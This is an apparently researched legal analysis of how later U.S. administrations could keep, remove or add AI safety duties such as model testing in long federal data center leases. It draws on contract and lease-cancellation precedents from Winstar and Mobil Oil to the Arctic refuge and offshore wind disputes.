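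GSA's instruction also covered leases of real property, according to Mondaq's *GSA Announces FAR Deviations to Enforce Executive Orders for Government Contractors*. Of the three cases, this comes closest to a data center lease, but GSA mostly rents space from private landlords, so the landlord would usually have had the duties.

The rule against free waivers does not seem to have slowed the removal of these clauses. The memos from Clark, the Department of Defense and the Department of Agriculture do not ask contracting officers to obtain anything in return for removing them. GSA said that its officials could change existing contracts without penalties for either side, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Issues Deviations to Federal Acquisition Regulations*. The government could answer that it was not giving away anything of value, because the Department of Labor later concluded that the affirmative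 action regulations were unconstitutional, and an unlawful demand would be worth nothing to the government. That argument would be much harder to make about a duty to test AI models.

It is unclear how many contracts agencies amended. The Department of Labor did not rescind its regulations until August 2026, effective October 26, about 21 months after Trump revoked the order. The department considered them to have no legal force in the meantime. Even after the rescission, Clark Hill's *Federal Contractors Gain Some Compliance Relief as DOL Eliminates EO 11246 Regulations* advised companies to account for obligations in their own contracts. So some contracts may still contain the clause, with no federal agency that wants to enforce it.

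### The contractor minimum wage

President Biden's Executive Order 14026 of April 2021 required a minimum wage of $15 an hour under certain federal contracts signed after January 30, 2022, including contracts for construction, services and concessions. The minimum rose with inflation and had reached $17.75 by the time President Trump revoked the order on March 14, 2025, according to J. J. Keller's *Federal contractor $17.75 minimum wage revoked* (2025).

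After Trump revoked Biden's minimum wage order for federal contractors, the Department of Labor announced that it was no longer enforcing the order or the regulation implementing it. As in the equal-opportunity case, the regulation outlasted the order. Mondaq's *Trump Revokes Biden Federal Contractor Minimum Wage Mandate* notes that Trump did not formally revoke the regulation but left no basis for enforcing it.

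Ogletree Deakins, a law firm, advised that existing contract clauses still bind contractors unless the contracting officer modifies them, even though the Department of Labor has stopped enforcing the revoked order. This is the clearest statement from the three cases that a signed term survives revocation, but the term may have little practical effect without enforcement.

A company whose 2023 service contract still contained the clause in March 2025 would have broken that contract by cutting its lowest wage from $17.75 to $13.30 an hour, the minimum under an older order from President Obama that Trump had left in place. The cut would have saved the company $4.45 for every hour worked. The Department of Labor would not have pursued the company. The agency that signed the contract could have done so in principle, but it would have been enforcing a policy that the president had just abandoned.

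Lawyers disagreed about which minimum wage legally applied. In *Trump Executive Order Affects Federal Contractor Minimum Wage*, Foley expected the older, lower minimum to cover contracts signed both before and after January 30, 2022. Littler described the position as uncertain, with an argument that the older order applied to contracts signed on or after March 14, 2025. Ogletree Deakins still uses the January 2022 date to determine which rules govern a contract. A cautious contractor might therefore have kept paying the higher wage for fear of a later claim. An unenforced clause can still affect behavior in this way, but only if the company believes somebody might enforce it later.

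There is less evidence that contracts were amended here than in the equal-opportunity case. Contracting officers could remove the clause, but it is unclear how many have.

### The vaccination clause

Biden's Executive Order 14042 of 2021 led agencies to add a COVID-19 clause to contracts for services, including construction. The clause required contractors, and subcontractors at any tier, to follow all workplace guidance published by a federal task force, including its vaccination requirements.

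In this case the government stopped enforcing the clause about 17 months before the president revoked the order. It paused enforcement in December 2021, after a federal court had blocked the mandate, and Biden revoked the order in May 2023. The pause lasted throughout that time, according to National Law Review's *COVID-19 Vaccination Mandate Revoked for Covered Contractors* (2023).

After the revocation, agencies gave contractors an unusually clear answer. The Civilian Agency Acquisition Council, which advises civilian agencies on purchasing rules, told those agencies not to include or enforce the clause "in any solicitation or contract" (CAAC, 2023). The task force announced, in a notice reproduced by the National Law Review, that the government would not enforce existing clauses. On May 15, three days after the revocation took effect, the Department of Education wrote to its contractors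 about the clause (Neal, 2023, *Revocation of Executive Order 14042*).

Here too, the obligation ended before the contracts were amended. GSA's *COVID Safety Protocols for Federal Contractors* (2023) reported on June 7 that the agency was still "taking steps to remove" the clause from contracts under which federal offices place repeated orders. The clause required contractors to follow the task force's guidance under the order, but the task force had already withdrawn all of that guidance, so the clause no longer required anything of them.

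A safety term could lose its effect in the same way. Biden's order on data centers would have required lessees to follow security standards chosen by the Commerce Department. If a lease required compliance with Commerce's current standards, Commerce could remove most of the duty by withdrawing them, without amending the lease. The parties could avoid this by copying the standards into the lease when they signed it. They would then need a way to update the copied standards, because security measures from 2026 would protect poorly against theft in 2046.

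### How well the three cases fit a lease

The cases are strong evidence that agencies follow a new president's policy on clauses they have already signed, but weaker evidence about long leases. Many purchase contracts last only a few years, so a clause that one administration ignores may expire before another wants to enforce it. A 50-year lease, such as the one the Air Force proposed for Edwards, would run through at least twelve presidential terms. If one administration did not enforce a safety duty in such a lease, the next still could, provided nobody had deleted it.

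The clauses were also standard text in large numbers of contracts, so a single memo could change the government's policy on all of them. A data center lease is negotiated more individually. If the government had accepted lower rent in exchange for a safety duty, giving up the duty for nothing would be easier to criticize, because the lower rent would show that the government had paid for it. But the lessee would want the duty deleted just as much, and officials could still ignore a breach. The lease's longer term gives more administrations a chance to enforce the duty but does not require any of them to do so.

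A duty set by statute is harder to remove than one set by executive order. When civilian agencies dropped the equal-opportunity clauses in 2025, they kept separate clauses protecting veterans and workers with disabilities because, as Clark explained, those clauses are based in statute. The president would have needed Congress to change the law to revoke them.

Even so, the Department of Labor weakened the disability rules by regulation in August 2026, as Crowell's *OFCCP Completes Overhaul of Federal Contractor Compliance Framework* reports. It abolished a goal that people with disabilities make up 7 percent of a contractor's workforce, according to Foley's *Federal Contractors Continue to Be Haunted by the Ghost of EO 11246*. Contractors must still take affirmative action, Proskauer's *OFCCP New Rule Eliminates Many Disability-Related Obligations* notes, but the department's requirements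 are now less detailed. If Congress required safety tests and left their content to an agency, the agency could weaken them in a similar way.

The table compares the four ways of imposing a safety duty and gives the cost of undoing the duty in each case. The row on contract terms assumes that the contract itself continues. If the government ended the whole contract, it could owe damages.

| Instrument | Who can undo it | How | At what cost |
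|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge, such as the September 2026 White House accord | The company | It stops complying | Public criticism and perhaps less favorable treatment by the government, but no claim for breach |
| Executive order | The president | A new order; agencies then rescind any regulations separately | Little legal cost; possible political cost |
| Contract term | The agency and the company together, by deletion; the agency alone, by non-enforcement | A signed amendment, or a decision not to act on breaches | The government should receive something in return for a deletion, though the rule is hard to police; non-enforcement is nearly free, but a later administration can reverse it |
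| Statute | Congress, by repeal; an agency can weaken the details if the statute leaves them to it | A new law, or a change of regulations | Votes in both houses and the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto; for regulations, usually months of public comment and possible lawsuits |

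## What can a later administration do to a signed lease?

A later administration can usually take back leased land if it is prepared to pay for breaking the lease. If the lease reserves a right to end it early, the administration may owe little or nothing. Adding a safety duty to a lease signed without one is harder. The administration would need the lessee's consent, a clause that already allows new duties, or an act of Congress that regulates AI developers in general. If the government imposed the duty only on its own tenant, it would probably breach the lease.

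### Revocation at will

An administration that wants to end a lease would first check whether it can revoke it at will, even without a breach by the lessee. On military land, section 2667(b)(3) of Title 10 of the U.S. Code makes that right the default. A lease "shall permit the Secretary to revoke the lease at any time" unless the Secretary determines that omitting this provision will promote the national defense or be in the public interest.

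The section does not define either phrase or require particular evidence. A Secretary can approve a term of more than five years without giving up the right to revoke, so a company could hold a 50-year lease that the military may end at any time. The lease may give the lessee the first right to buy the land if the military revokes the lease in order to sell, but the section does not entitle the lessee to any payment for its buildings.

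If the Secretary leaves the provision out, a later Secretary cannot restore it by taking a different view of the public interest, because the signed lease would contain no such right. But a later administration might argue that nobody with authority made the required determination, so the military had no power to omit the provision. A careful lessee would want the determination in writing before building.

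The company's lenders would want the Secretary to waive the right to revoke at will even more than the company would. Developers of large projects often borrow through a leasehold mortgage, a loan secured on the tenant's rights under the lease. If the Secretary revoked the lease, those rights would end and the lender would lose its security. Lenders usually protect themselves with a right to cure the tenant's breach, but that wouldn't help here because the Secretary could revoke the lease without a breach. A bank would therefore have good reason to refuse to finance one of the Air Force's projects without the waiver.

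Lenders might accept a narrower right, such as revocation in a national emergency, with long notice and an agreed payment. Section 2667 could complicate the payment, because it forbids leases that commit the department to paying more than $500,000 a year. The terms lenders have accepted are not publicly known.

The laws DOE cited for the Paducah site do not appear to require a revocation clause, so DOE's right to end a lease early would have to come from the lease itself. One example is the right to terminate over security risks that DOE proposed at Oak Ridge. A DOE lessee therefore starts from a somewhat stronger position than a military lessee, although negotiation could reverse that.

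### How a court treated a reserved right

*Penn-Ohio Steel Corporation v. United States*, a 1965 U.S. Court of Claims case, gives some idea of how much a reserved right can save the government. Penn-Ohio leased a Navy steel plant at Birdsboro, Pennsylvania, in 1948 under the predecessor of section 2667. The lease ran for five years, with options for ten more. The Navy could end it on 120 days' notice if the Secretary decided that national defense required this, or without notice during a national emergency.

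During the Korean War, the Army wanted another company to make tank parts at the plant. Penn-Ohio agreed to move out, and the Navy promised to let it return when the work was finished. The work ended in November 1953, but the Navy did not let Penn-Ohio back in. In June 1954 the Secretary ended the lease on national-defense grounds, effective October 19.

Penn-Ohio sued for more than $3.5 million. The court found that the Navy had broken its promise but allowed damages only for the 11 months before the termination took effect. Penn-Ohio got nothing for the years remaining under its options.

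The court examined the Secretary's reasons. Some Navy officials had wanted to end the lease because the Army was spending about $32 million on the plant instead of the $10 million first estimated. The court upheld the termination because the Army also had a genuine military reason, to keep the plant ready to make tank parts in another war. A Secretary who wanted to remove a data center for political reasons would likewise need a defense reason that the record supported, but the political motive might not invalidate the decision.

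In the same case, a Navy contracting officer had agreed by telephone to improve Penn-Ohio's terms, but the court refused to enforce the improvement because the Secretary had never approved it. A safety duty that a local official added to a lease without authority would be unenforceable for the same reason.

### Why the usual remedy is money

If the government evicts a lessee when the lease gives it no right to end the lease early, the lessee can sue but generally cannot force the government to honor the lease. The United States is immune from lawsuits unless it consents to them, and its main consent to contract claims is the Tucker Act of 1887. Companies bring large claims under this act in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but generally cannot order an agency to let a lessee stay.

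Federal district courts can issue injunctions against agencies, but courts have generally interpreted the Tucker Act as ruling out injunctions when the claim is really about a contract. A lessee might avoid this by arguing that the agency violated a statute or the Constitution, and companies have tried such arguments against lease cancellations since 2022. The Congressional Research Service (2012) discusses claims that federal interference with a contract amounts to a taking of property, which also normally lead to compensation. Even a lessee with a perfect lease could lose its land through eminent domain, the government's power to take property for public use with payment.

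An administration with a large enough budget can therefore break the lease and pay damages. The official who decides to break it may not have to find the money, because such judgments normally come out of a permanent federal fund, not the agency's budget.

The threat of a lawsuit can influence the government even before a court rules. In the Penn-Ohio dispute, the Army's lawyers believed that the company could not get an injunction against eviction. Army procurement officials still worried that a lawsuit might tie up the plant for a long time when they urgently needed tank parts. The U.S. Court of Claims concluded that the Navy had in effect promised to let Penn-Ohio return in exchange for avoiding that lawsuit.

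### Can a new law excuse the government?

The government has two special defenses when it breaks a contract because the law has changed. Both came up in the Supreme Court case *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), which arose from the collapse of many savings and loan associations, or thrifts, in the 1980s.

Federal regulators insured the thrifts' deposits but did not have enough money to close all the failing ones, so they persuaded healthier companies and outside investors to take them over instead. The new owners could count "supervisory goodwill" toward their required capital. This goodwill was the amount by which the purchase price exceeded the fair value of the thrift's identifiable assets. Without this intangible asset, some of the merged thrifts would have broken the capital rules from their first day.

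Winstar took over a Minnesota thrift that would have cost the government about $12 million to close. The government contributed $5.6 million and let Winstar write off the goodwill over 35 years. In 1989, Congress stopped thrifts from counting goodwill this way. Regulators then seized Winstar's thrift and another company's thrift in the case.

Seven of the nine justices held that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages, although they did not all agree on why. Justice Souter's opinion, which three other justices mostly joined, treated the promises as a kind of insurance. Regulators could promise to pay for losses caused by a change in the law, even though they could not stop Congress from making one.

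The government first relied on the unmistakability doctrine. Under this rule, courts do not read a contract as giving up a sovereign power, such as the power to tax or regulate, unless it does so in unmistakable terms. Justice Souter thought the rule did not apply because the companies wanted money for a broken promise, not an exemption from the new law. He contrasted their claim with one for a tax rebate, since granting a rebate would cancel the tax. Justice Scalia, writing for three justices, thought the rule did apply but that the government's promises were clear enough to satisfy it.

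The doctrine would probably not help a government that evicted a data center, because paying the lessee would not stop Congress from passing any law. It would be a serious obstacle for a lessee that claimed to be exempt from AI regulation. If the lease only gives a company the land for 50 years, a court is very unlikely to find an implied promise that Congress will never regulate the models trained there.

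The government's other argument was the sovereign acts doctrine, which protects it when a "public and general" law interferes with one of its contracts. In an earlier case, *Horowitz v. United States*, the Army's ordnance department sold silk and promised to ship it by a certain time. Another federal body then banned freight shipments of silk. The price fell before the silk arrived, but the buyer could not recover damages because the same ban would also have excused a private seller.

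That defense failed for the thrift regulators. In a part of the opinion that only three justices supported, Justice Souter wrote that the 1989 law was not general enough, because it had the substantial effect of freeing the government from its own bad bargains. Four justices agreed that the defense would fail even for a general law, because changes in capital rules were foreseeable when the parties signed and the contracts had already put that risk on the government.

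Whether a data center tenant could recover damages would depend largely on whom the new law affected. If Congress ordered DOE to cancel its AI leases, the government would probably owe damages, because it would be using its lawmaking power to escape its own contracts. If Congress temporarily banned all training runs above a certain size, wherever they took place, a tenant on federal land would be in the same position as a tenant of a private landlord, and would probably get no damages unless the government had promised in the lease to cover that risk.

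### How much a lessee might recover

The largest award discussed here came from a dispute over oil leases. According to *Amber Resources Co. v. United States* (Bruggink, 2005), by 2005 the government had held more than $1.22 billion in upfront payments for over 20 years, in exchange for 40 undeveloped leases off California. The companies relied on suspensions to keep the leases from expiring while they sought permission to drill. Congress's 1990 amendment to the coastal law gave states a role in that process, and the government later revoked the suspensions.

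The companies sued in 2002 and won. In 2008 a federal appeals court upheld restitution, which returns what a party has paid under a broken contract. RTTNews' *Appeals Court Upholds Oil Lease Ruling Against U.S. Government* put the total at more than $1.1 billion for nearly a dozen companies.

The government breached the leases when it applied the new law by revoking the suspensions, according to FindLaw's *Amber Res. Co. v. US* (2008). The appeals court held that Congress had not repudiated the leases just by passing the law. A data center lessee might likewise have to wait for an agency to act on a hostile law before claiming a breach.

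The court also refused to add the companies' development costs to the award. This would be a serious problem for a data center lessee that asked only for restitution. An oil company pays much of its money to the government at the start, so getting the payment back is valuable. A data center company pays rent over time and spends far more on construction. At Paducah, Brookfield's estimate implies roughly $30 billion for construction and power, almost none of which would be a payment to DOE. (The owner could at least move the servers and chips.)

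To recover more, the lessee would have to claim damages for its spending or lost profits. Nycal, which owned 4.25 percent of two California oil leases, gave up restitution to seek lost profits, as Justia's *NYCAL Offshore Dev. Corp. v. United States* (2014) describes. After a trial, the U.S. Court of Federal Claims found that Nycal had not proven that it was entitled to those profits.

A data center owner with a paying tenant would have better evidence of lost profits than Nycal, which had to estimate profits from oil that nobody had yet produced. SB Energy, for instance, could point to OpenAI's 20-year lease at Piketon. But the government would argue that SB Energy could have used some of its money and equipment elsewhere. A lease that set the payment for early termination in advance would avoid much of this dispute and make the cost of ending the lease clearer.

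### Adding a duty to a signed lease

A later administration may want stronger safety duties, such as regular evaluations of the models, without removing the lessee or shutting down the data center. The best precedent for this situation is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mobil Oil Exploration & Producing Southeast, Inc. v. United States* (2000), which involved oil leases off North Carolina.

In 1981 Mobil and Marathon paid the government $156 million upfront for 10-year renewable leases. The leases did not guarantee that the companies could drill, because they first needed several permissions, including the Department of the Interior's approval of an exploration plan. If a plan met the legal standards, the department had to approve it within 30 days.

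The Outer Banks Protection Act took effect on August 18, 1990, two days before the companies submitted their final plan. It created a panel of scientists to study the environmental risks and barred Interior from approving any plan for at least 13 months. Interior told North Carolina's governor that the plan was "approvable in all respects" but that the law prevented approval. Interior never approved or rejected the plan.

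The government argued that the companies had agreed to this possibility, because their leases were "subject to" a list of laws and regulations. The list covered:

- the main offshore leasing law and two sections of the law that set up DOE
- regulations already issued under those laws
- future regulations under those laws to prevent waste and conserve offshore resources
- "all other applicable statutes and regulations."

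The government needed the last item to include the 1990 law, but the Court held that the item covered only laws that already existed when the parties signed. If it had included every future law, the parties would have had no reason to mention certain future regulations separately. The Court added that without some limit on new requirements, the companies would have paid $156 million for "next to nothing."

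Interior also had an existing power to suspend leases while it carried out an environmental analysis. The government argued that the panel's study was such an analysis. The Court rejected this argument too, because it would have let the government use the existing power to add the new law's requirements to the leases.

This part of the ruling matters for vague safety language in data center leases. In its Oak Ridge request, for example, DOE asked for a plan covering "other security risks." If a lease included that phrase but limited future requirements as the oil leases did, a later administration would struggle to use the phrase to impose a model evaluation program that Congress created ten years after signing.

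The government also argued that its breach had caused no harm because North Carolina had objected to the drilling, so the companies might never have been able to drill. The Court compared the leases to a lottery ticket. A buyer who never receives the ticket can get the price back without proving that it would have won. Eight justices agreed, and a lower court later confirmed that the companies should get back their full payments, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Marathon Oil Co. v. United States*.

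Justice Stevens agreed that the government had broken the leases but thought it should pay, at most, for the harm caused by the delay. His approach would make a new safety duty much cheaper for the government. If Congress held up a data center's permits for three months while an agency tested a model, the lessee could claim damages for the delay but not the return of everything it had paid. Even the majority's approach allows restitution only for a substantial breach. The Court stressed that the delay was at least 13 months, not a few days or weeks, and that the new law had changed the approval process in several other ways.

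### When the government keeps the power to change the rules

The government won a similar argument at the Supreme Court in *Bowen v. Public Agencies Opposed to Social Security Entrapment* (1986). In 1951 California had agreed with the federal government to bring state and local employees into Social Security, with the right to withdraw them on two years' notice. By 1983 the state had filed notices covering about 34,000 workers. Congress then ended the right to withdraw, even for employers that had already given notice.

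The Court ruled unanimously against California. When Congress passed the Social Security Act in 1935, it reserved the right to "alter, amend, or repeal" any part of it. California's agreement stated that it was "in conformity with" the section that let states join, and its withdrawal clause copied that section's wording. The Court concluded that California had known Congress could change the agreement by changing the law.

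The Court also held that the right to withdraw was not property the government had to pay for. California had not bargained for the clause or given anything separate in return for it. A data center lessee would have a stronger position here, because it negotiates its lease and pays for the land. Oil companies that had spent $156 million had also more clearly bought something than California, which had accepted a standard term.

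The leasing laws do not seem to reserve for the government the kind of power that decided the Social Security case. Section 2667 lets the Secretary choose lease terms that promote national defense or the public interest, and it makes leases revocable by default. This gives the military broad power before it signs, but the section does not expressly let it rewrite the terms later while keeping the tenant and the rent. An agency that wants that power should reserve it in the lease.

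### A 50-year lease with and without a clause on future rules

Suppose the Air Force signs a 50-year lease in 2027 that omits the right to revoke at will. In 2035, a new administration wants an outside team to test every frontier model trained at the site.

If the lease has no clause on future safety rules, the Air Force can ask for the tests, but the lessee can refuse without breaching the lease. If the Air Force then closed the gates or withheld a promised permission, it would probably be in breach itself. A law requiring the tests only at data centers on federal land would raise much the same problem as the Outer Banks law. The lessee would have to obey it but could argue that the government owed compensation for changing the bargain.

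A law that covered all frontier developers would be much safer for the government. The developer would have to allow the tests because it trained frontier models, regardless of the lease, and the sovereign acts doctrine would probably defeat a claim for the cost. The law would also apply to a developer that was only a customer of the lessee. But it would need votes in Congress, and supporters of lease conditions often hope to avoid that.

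If the lease does require the lessee to comply with future safety rules, the Air Force could adopt the testing rule and treat a refusal as a breach. The lessee could still argue that the rule went beyond what the clause covers, so the outcome would depend heavily on the clause's wording.

| What the lease requires | Likely effect of a testing rule in 2035 that applies only to federal tenants |
|---|---|
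| Compliance with laws in force at signing | The lessee could probably claim a breach if the government enforced the rule |
| Compliance with "all applicable laws" | Uncertain; the lessee would have to obey a valid law but might still be owed compensation |
| Compliance with future rules on site security | A rule on locks or cyberattacks would bind the lessee; one on dangerous model abilities probably would not |
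| Compliance with future AI safety rules, at the lessee's expense | The rule would bind the lessee, if it fell within the clause |

The thrift cases show that a promise to obey "all applicable laws" may not protect the government from claims when it changes those laws. One of the companies had promised to comply with all applicable federal laws and regulations, so the government argued that its own obligations could change with the rules. Justice Souter answered that the company had to obey the new capital rules, but that nothing in the clause stopped it from suing the government for the loss they caused. He noted that both sides could have avoided the dispute with clearer language, and cited a case in which the government had expressly reserved the right to change capital requirements without owing the thrift anything.

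He also cited *Hills Materials Co. v. Rice*, in which a court read a contract as including the safety regulations in force at signing and making the government pay the cost of new ones. A lease that listed today's AI safety standards could have the same unintended result unless it also stated that the lessee must follow later versions and pay for doing so.

If an agency made the clause completely open-ended, a lender could not estimate the cost of obeying every rule that officials might issue before 2077, and it might treat the clause as only slightly better than revocation at will. A court might also interpret the clause narrowly, following the reasoning in the Mobil case that a company is unlikely to spend large sums on rights that the other side can remove whenever it likes. The Court noted in *Bowen* that even where Congress has reserved a power to amend, it cannot use that power to take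 property a company has already acquired.

A narrower clause would be easier to finance and defend. It could cover rules on only a few subjects, such as testing for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights. It could name the body that may issue those rules, give the lessee a year to comply, and limit the yearly cost of compliance. The clause would also need a minimum standard, so that a later administration could not make the duty meaningless by weakening the rules.

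### Protection for leases without safety duties

Contract law would make it hard for a later president to remove a safety duty from a signed lease or to add one that was left out. Gordon, in an article on spending laws that work like contracts, argues that contract law gives stronger remedies against a later government than public law can. A company that never accepted a safety duty can also use those remedies against a later attempt to impose one.

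This is a practical concern because the agencies are negotiating now. If the Army signs a 25-year lease in 2028 without a clause on AI safety, a president who takes office in January 2029 will inherit a lease that runs until 2053.

Someone who expects later administrations to care more about AI safety than the current one might therefore prefer short leases, or leases the military can revoke, to long, secure leases with weak safety terms.

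The new administration would still have some bargaining power. If the lease were revocable at will, the military could threaten to end it unless the lessee accepted the tests. An agency without that right could wait until the lessee needed something, such as more land, a longer term or approval of a new subtenant. DOE appears to be leasing the Piketon site in pieces, so it could ask for safety duties in return for the next parcel even if the first lease contained none.

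Congress used a comparable method in the Reclamation Reform Act of 1982, which changed the landholding limits and prices for farm water from federal projects. According to a brief by the U.S. Department of Justice, water districts with existing contracts did not have to amend them to adopt the new terms. But the act made some water more expensive for landholders in districts that kept their old contracts, and some of these landholders sued, claiming that the government had taken their property. An administration could similarly leave a data center lease unchanged and reserve new federal benefits for lessees that agreed to testing. How well this worked would depend on how much the lessee still wanted from the government once its data center was running.

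## How have attempts to cancel federal leases ended?

The federal government has rarely ended a large lease quickly against the lessee's will. In the 1920s it won back two naval oil reserves, but it had to prove fraud, and the lawsuits took about three years or more. Recent cancellations of oil and mining leases have led to disputes that outlasted the administration that canceled the leases. The government ended leases most quickly in 2026, when it agreed to pay wind companies to give up leases on which they had built nothing.

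An agency may cancel a lease because the lessee breached it, because there was a flaw in how the agency issued it, or because government policy has changed. Enforcing a safety duty would normally mean cancelling for breach, and there is very little evidence of how that works when the lessee has already built something large.

### Cancellation for breach

Cancelling a federal lease can become harder once the site is in use. One example is the set of rules for oil leases in the National Petroleum Reserve in Alaska, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Alaska quotes in *Alaska Industrial Development and Export Authority v. U.S. Department of the Interior* (2025). If a lessee breaks the law or the lease terms before the lease is producing oil, an official can cancel it if the breach continues for 30 days after notice. Once the lease is producing, only a court can cancel it.

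These rules do not apply to data centers, and a DOE or Army lease could set a different procedure. Under similar rules, the landlord could take back an empty field in about a month but would have to sue to remove a running data center.

It is hard to find a case in which a federal agency cancelled a lease for breach after the lessee had built something on the scale of a data center. The Penn-Ohio steel plant was large, but the Navy owned it and ended the lease for national-defense reasons. The offshore wind projects that the government halted in December 2025 were also large and partly built, but the government cited national security and did not claim that the developers had breached their leases.

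A court might still enforce such a cancellation, despite the lack of cases. A company with billions of dollars invested in a site has a strong reason to fix a breach during the cure period, and so do its lenders. Other disputes may end in private settlements. But some safety breaches cannot be fixed in 30 days, or at all. If a developer releases a model before a required test, running the test a month later will not bring back the copies people have downloaded.

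### Fraud at Teapot Dome

The government's clearest success in canceling leases followed a bribery scandal. In 1922 Interior Secretary Albert Fall leased the Navy's oil reserve at Teapot Dome, Wyoming, to Harry Sinclair's Mammoth Oil, and the reserve at Elk Hills, California, to Edward Doheny's Pan American Petroleum. Fall received large payments from both men.

Congress directed President Coolidge in February 1924 to sue to cancel the Elk Hills and Teapot Dome leases, and the government filed its lawsuits in March. The Wyoming court appointed receivers (neutral managers) to look after the Teapot Dome field during the case. The Supreme Court upheld the cancellation of the Elk Hills leases in February 1927 and of the Teapot Dome lease that October.

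Pan American had built fuel tanks for the Navy at Pearl Harbor and filled them with oil as part of its deal. The Supreme Court refused to credit the company for the cost. The ruling is the closest precedent for a lessee losing a large investment without compensation, although the tanks were in Hawaii, not on the leased land.

The leases were cancelled because they had been obtained corruptly, so the case would help a federal landlord most if a company had cheated to win its site. For example, a bidder that hid a foreign owner from DOE might lose both the land and its claim for compensation. The case would help less against a lessee that signed honestly but refused a model evaluation five years later.

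### Leases with a flaw from the start

In *Boesche v. Udall* (1963), the Supreme Court let the Interior Department cancel a lease without suing first. Boesche had applied for an oil and gas lease on 80 acres but left out an adjoining 40-acre tract that the department's rules required him to include. The Court held that the Secretary of the Interior's general powers over public land included canceling a lease that was invalid when issued, unless Congress had withdrawn that authority.

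An agency may therefore find it easier to cancel a lease over a mistake in the original paperwork than over the lessee's later conduct. This could matter for data centers because their leases also depend on formal steps, such as an environmental review. It is unclear whether DOE or the Army could use the same reasoning, since *Boesche* rested on Interior's powers over public land.

#### The Arctic Refuge leases

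The Interior Department relied on *Boesche* when it cancelled seven oil leases in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge in 2023. The lessee was the Alaska Industrial Development and Export Authority (AIDEA), a state-owned corporation. AIDEA had signed the 10-year leases on January 13, 2021, a week before President Biden took office. They covered 365,775 acres.

On his first day in office, Biden ordered a temporary halt to the leasing program, citing legal problems with its environmental review. Interior suspended AIDEA's leases on June 1, 2021 and cancelled them on September 6, 2023. It said the original review had not considered a smaller project, properly examined the effects on subsistence hunting, or adequately counted greenhouse gas emissions.

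AIDEA sued in October 2023 under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets federal courts set aside unlawful agency decisions. Judge Sharon Gleason ruled for AIDEA on March 25, 2025. Congress had told Interior to run the refuge program like the one in the National Petroleum Reserve, where Interior needs a court order to cancel leases known to contain valuable oil. By adopting that rule, Congress had withdrawn the power that *Boesche* recognized.

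Interior had argued that the rule covered only breaches by lessees and that it had no obvious way to sue over its own mistake. Gleason answered that the department could ask a court to declare the leases invalid. She did not decide whether the environmental review was flawed or whether, as AIDEA claimed, Interior had used the flaw as a pretext for changing policy. A later administration could therefore still raise the same defects if it followed the right procedure.

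AIDEA got its leases back, instead of only money, because it showed that Interior had violated a statute. A data center lessee could try the same approach if DOE skipped a legally required step.

The cancellation then lost its main defender when the administration changed. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum reinstated the leases in October 2025, according to E&E News' *Burgum advances Alaska drilling, mining and wildlife refuge road*. Tribal and environmental groups took over the defense and asked an appeals court to restore the cancellation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Biden Legally Cancelled Arctic Refuge Oil Leases, Groups Argue* (2025). The court scheduled arguments for September 15, 2026, and does not appear to have ruled.

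The dispute over money is also unresolved. In 2024, Alaska filed a separate claim for "hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars" in lost royalties and other revenue, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Arctic National Wildlife Refuge*. A court paused that claim in February 2025. Knik Arm Services, a smaller leaseholder, asked to give up its lease in 2022, and the government refunded its purchase price and rent.

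AIDEA had still not begun searching for oil by November 2026. It was waiting for a federal permit for a seismic survey and did not expect a decision before mid-January, according to Alaska Public Media's *Oil hunt in Arctic refuge is on hold until at least mid-January* (2026). States, tribes and environmental groups are asking Judge Gleason to overturn the leasing plan itself, so AIDEA could still lose the lease it signed almost six years ago.

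In July 2026 the Trump administration also tried to limit what its successors could do in the refuge by settling two related lawsuits. It agreed not to restrict oil leasing there until equipment covers at least 2,000 acres, and KTOO's *Under new agreement, federal government limits obstacles to oil leasing* (2026) describes the change as permanent. An administration that opposed safety duties could similarly settle with a data center lessee by promising that the agency would never require model evaluations. A later administration might then have to challenge the settlement before it could require them.

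#### Twin Metals and Solenex

In early 2022, the Biden administration cancelled two federal leases in Minnesota held by Twin Metals, a subsidiary of the Chilean mining company Antofagasta, saying the previous administration had renewed them unlawfully. The company had proposed a $1.7 billion copper and nickel mine near the Boundary Waters wilderness but had not built it, according to FOX 9's *Boundary Waters mining ban ends after Trump approves rolled back protections*. Twin Metals sued to have the leases declared valid, and a judge dismissed the case in 2023.

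Congress and President Trump lifted a separate 20-year ban on mining in the area in April 2026, but this did not restore Twin Metals' leases, which had been cancelled more than four years earlier. The company still had no right to mine the federal land. Its appeal was pending at that point, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump lifts ban on mining near Boundary Waters* (2026).

The planned mine also crosses state and private land. FOX 9's *Minnesota DNR cancels Twin Metals mineral lease* reports that Minnesota cancelled one of the company's state leases effective November 10, 2026. A data center campus on both federal and private land, such as Piketon, could similarly depend on more than one landlord.

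The Solenex dispute lasted even longer. Interior issued an oil and gas lease on about 6,200 acres near Glacier National Park in Montana in 1982, then suspended drilling for decades. In 2013 Solenex, which had acquired the lease, sued over the delay. Interior cancelled the lease in 2016, saying the original environmental and historic-preservation reviews had been inadequate.

A district judge restored Solenex's lease in 2018. An appeals court reversed that decision in 2020 because the long delay did not by itself make the cancellation unlawful, but the district judge restored the lease again in 2022. In 2023, after 41 years in which nobody had drilled a well under the lease, Solenex gave it up for $2.6 million from a private foundation.

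### Changes of policy

The Trump administration has openly opposed offshore wind, and its actions are the best recent evidence of how courts treat attempts to stop large projects during construction. In April 2025 the Interior Department halted Empire Wind, off New York, then lifted the order about a month later after talks with the state. Equinor, the developer, estimated that the delay cost about $50 million a week.

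In August the Interior Department stopped work on Revolution Wind, a wind farm off Rhode Island that was about 80 percent complete. A federal judge let work resume a month later.

In December 2025 the government suspended work on five projects at once, citing national security: Vineyard Wind, Revolution Wind, Empire Wind, Sunrise Wind and Coastal Virginia Offshore Wind. Developers and states sued, and judges had let all five resume within about six weeks. According to Newsmax's *2 More Companies Walk Away from US Offshore Wind Leases* (2026), the judges essentially found that the government had not shown a risk so imminent that construction had to stop. gCaptain's *Trump Expands Offshore Wind Buyout Strategy With New Deals* adds that they repeatedly found the suspensions likely unlawful or too broad.

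The administration had more success with projects that had not started construction. In March 2026 TotalEnergies agreed to surrender two leases for about $928 million and to put the money into oil and gas. Bluepoint Wind and Golden State Wind made similar agreements in April. Interior is to refund up to $765 million for Bluepoint's lease and about $120 million for Golden State's after equal investments in fossil-fuel or energy projects. Both companies promised not to pursue new offshore wind projects in the United States.

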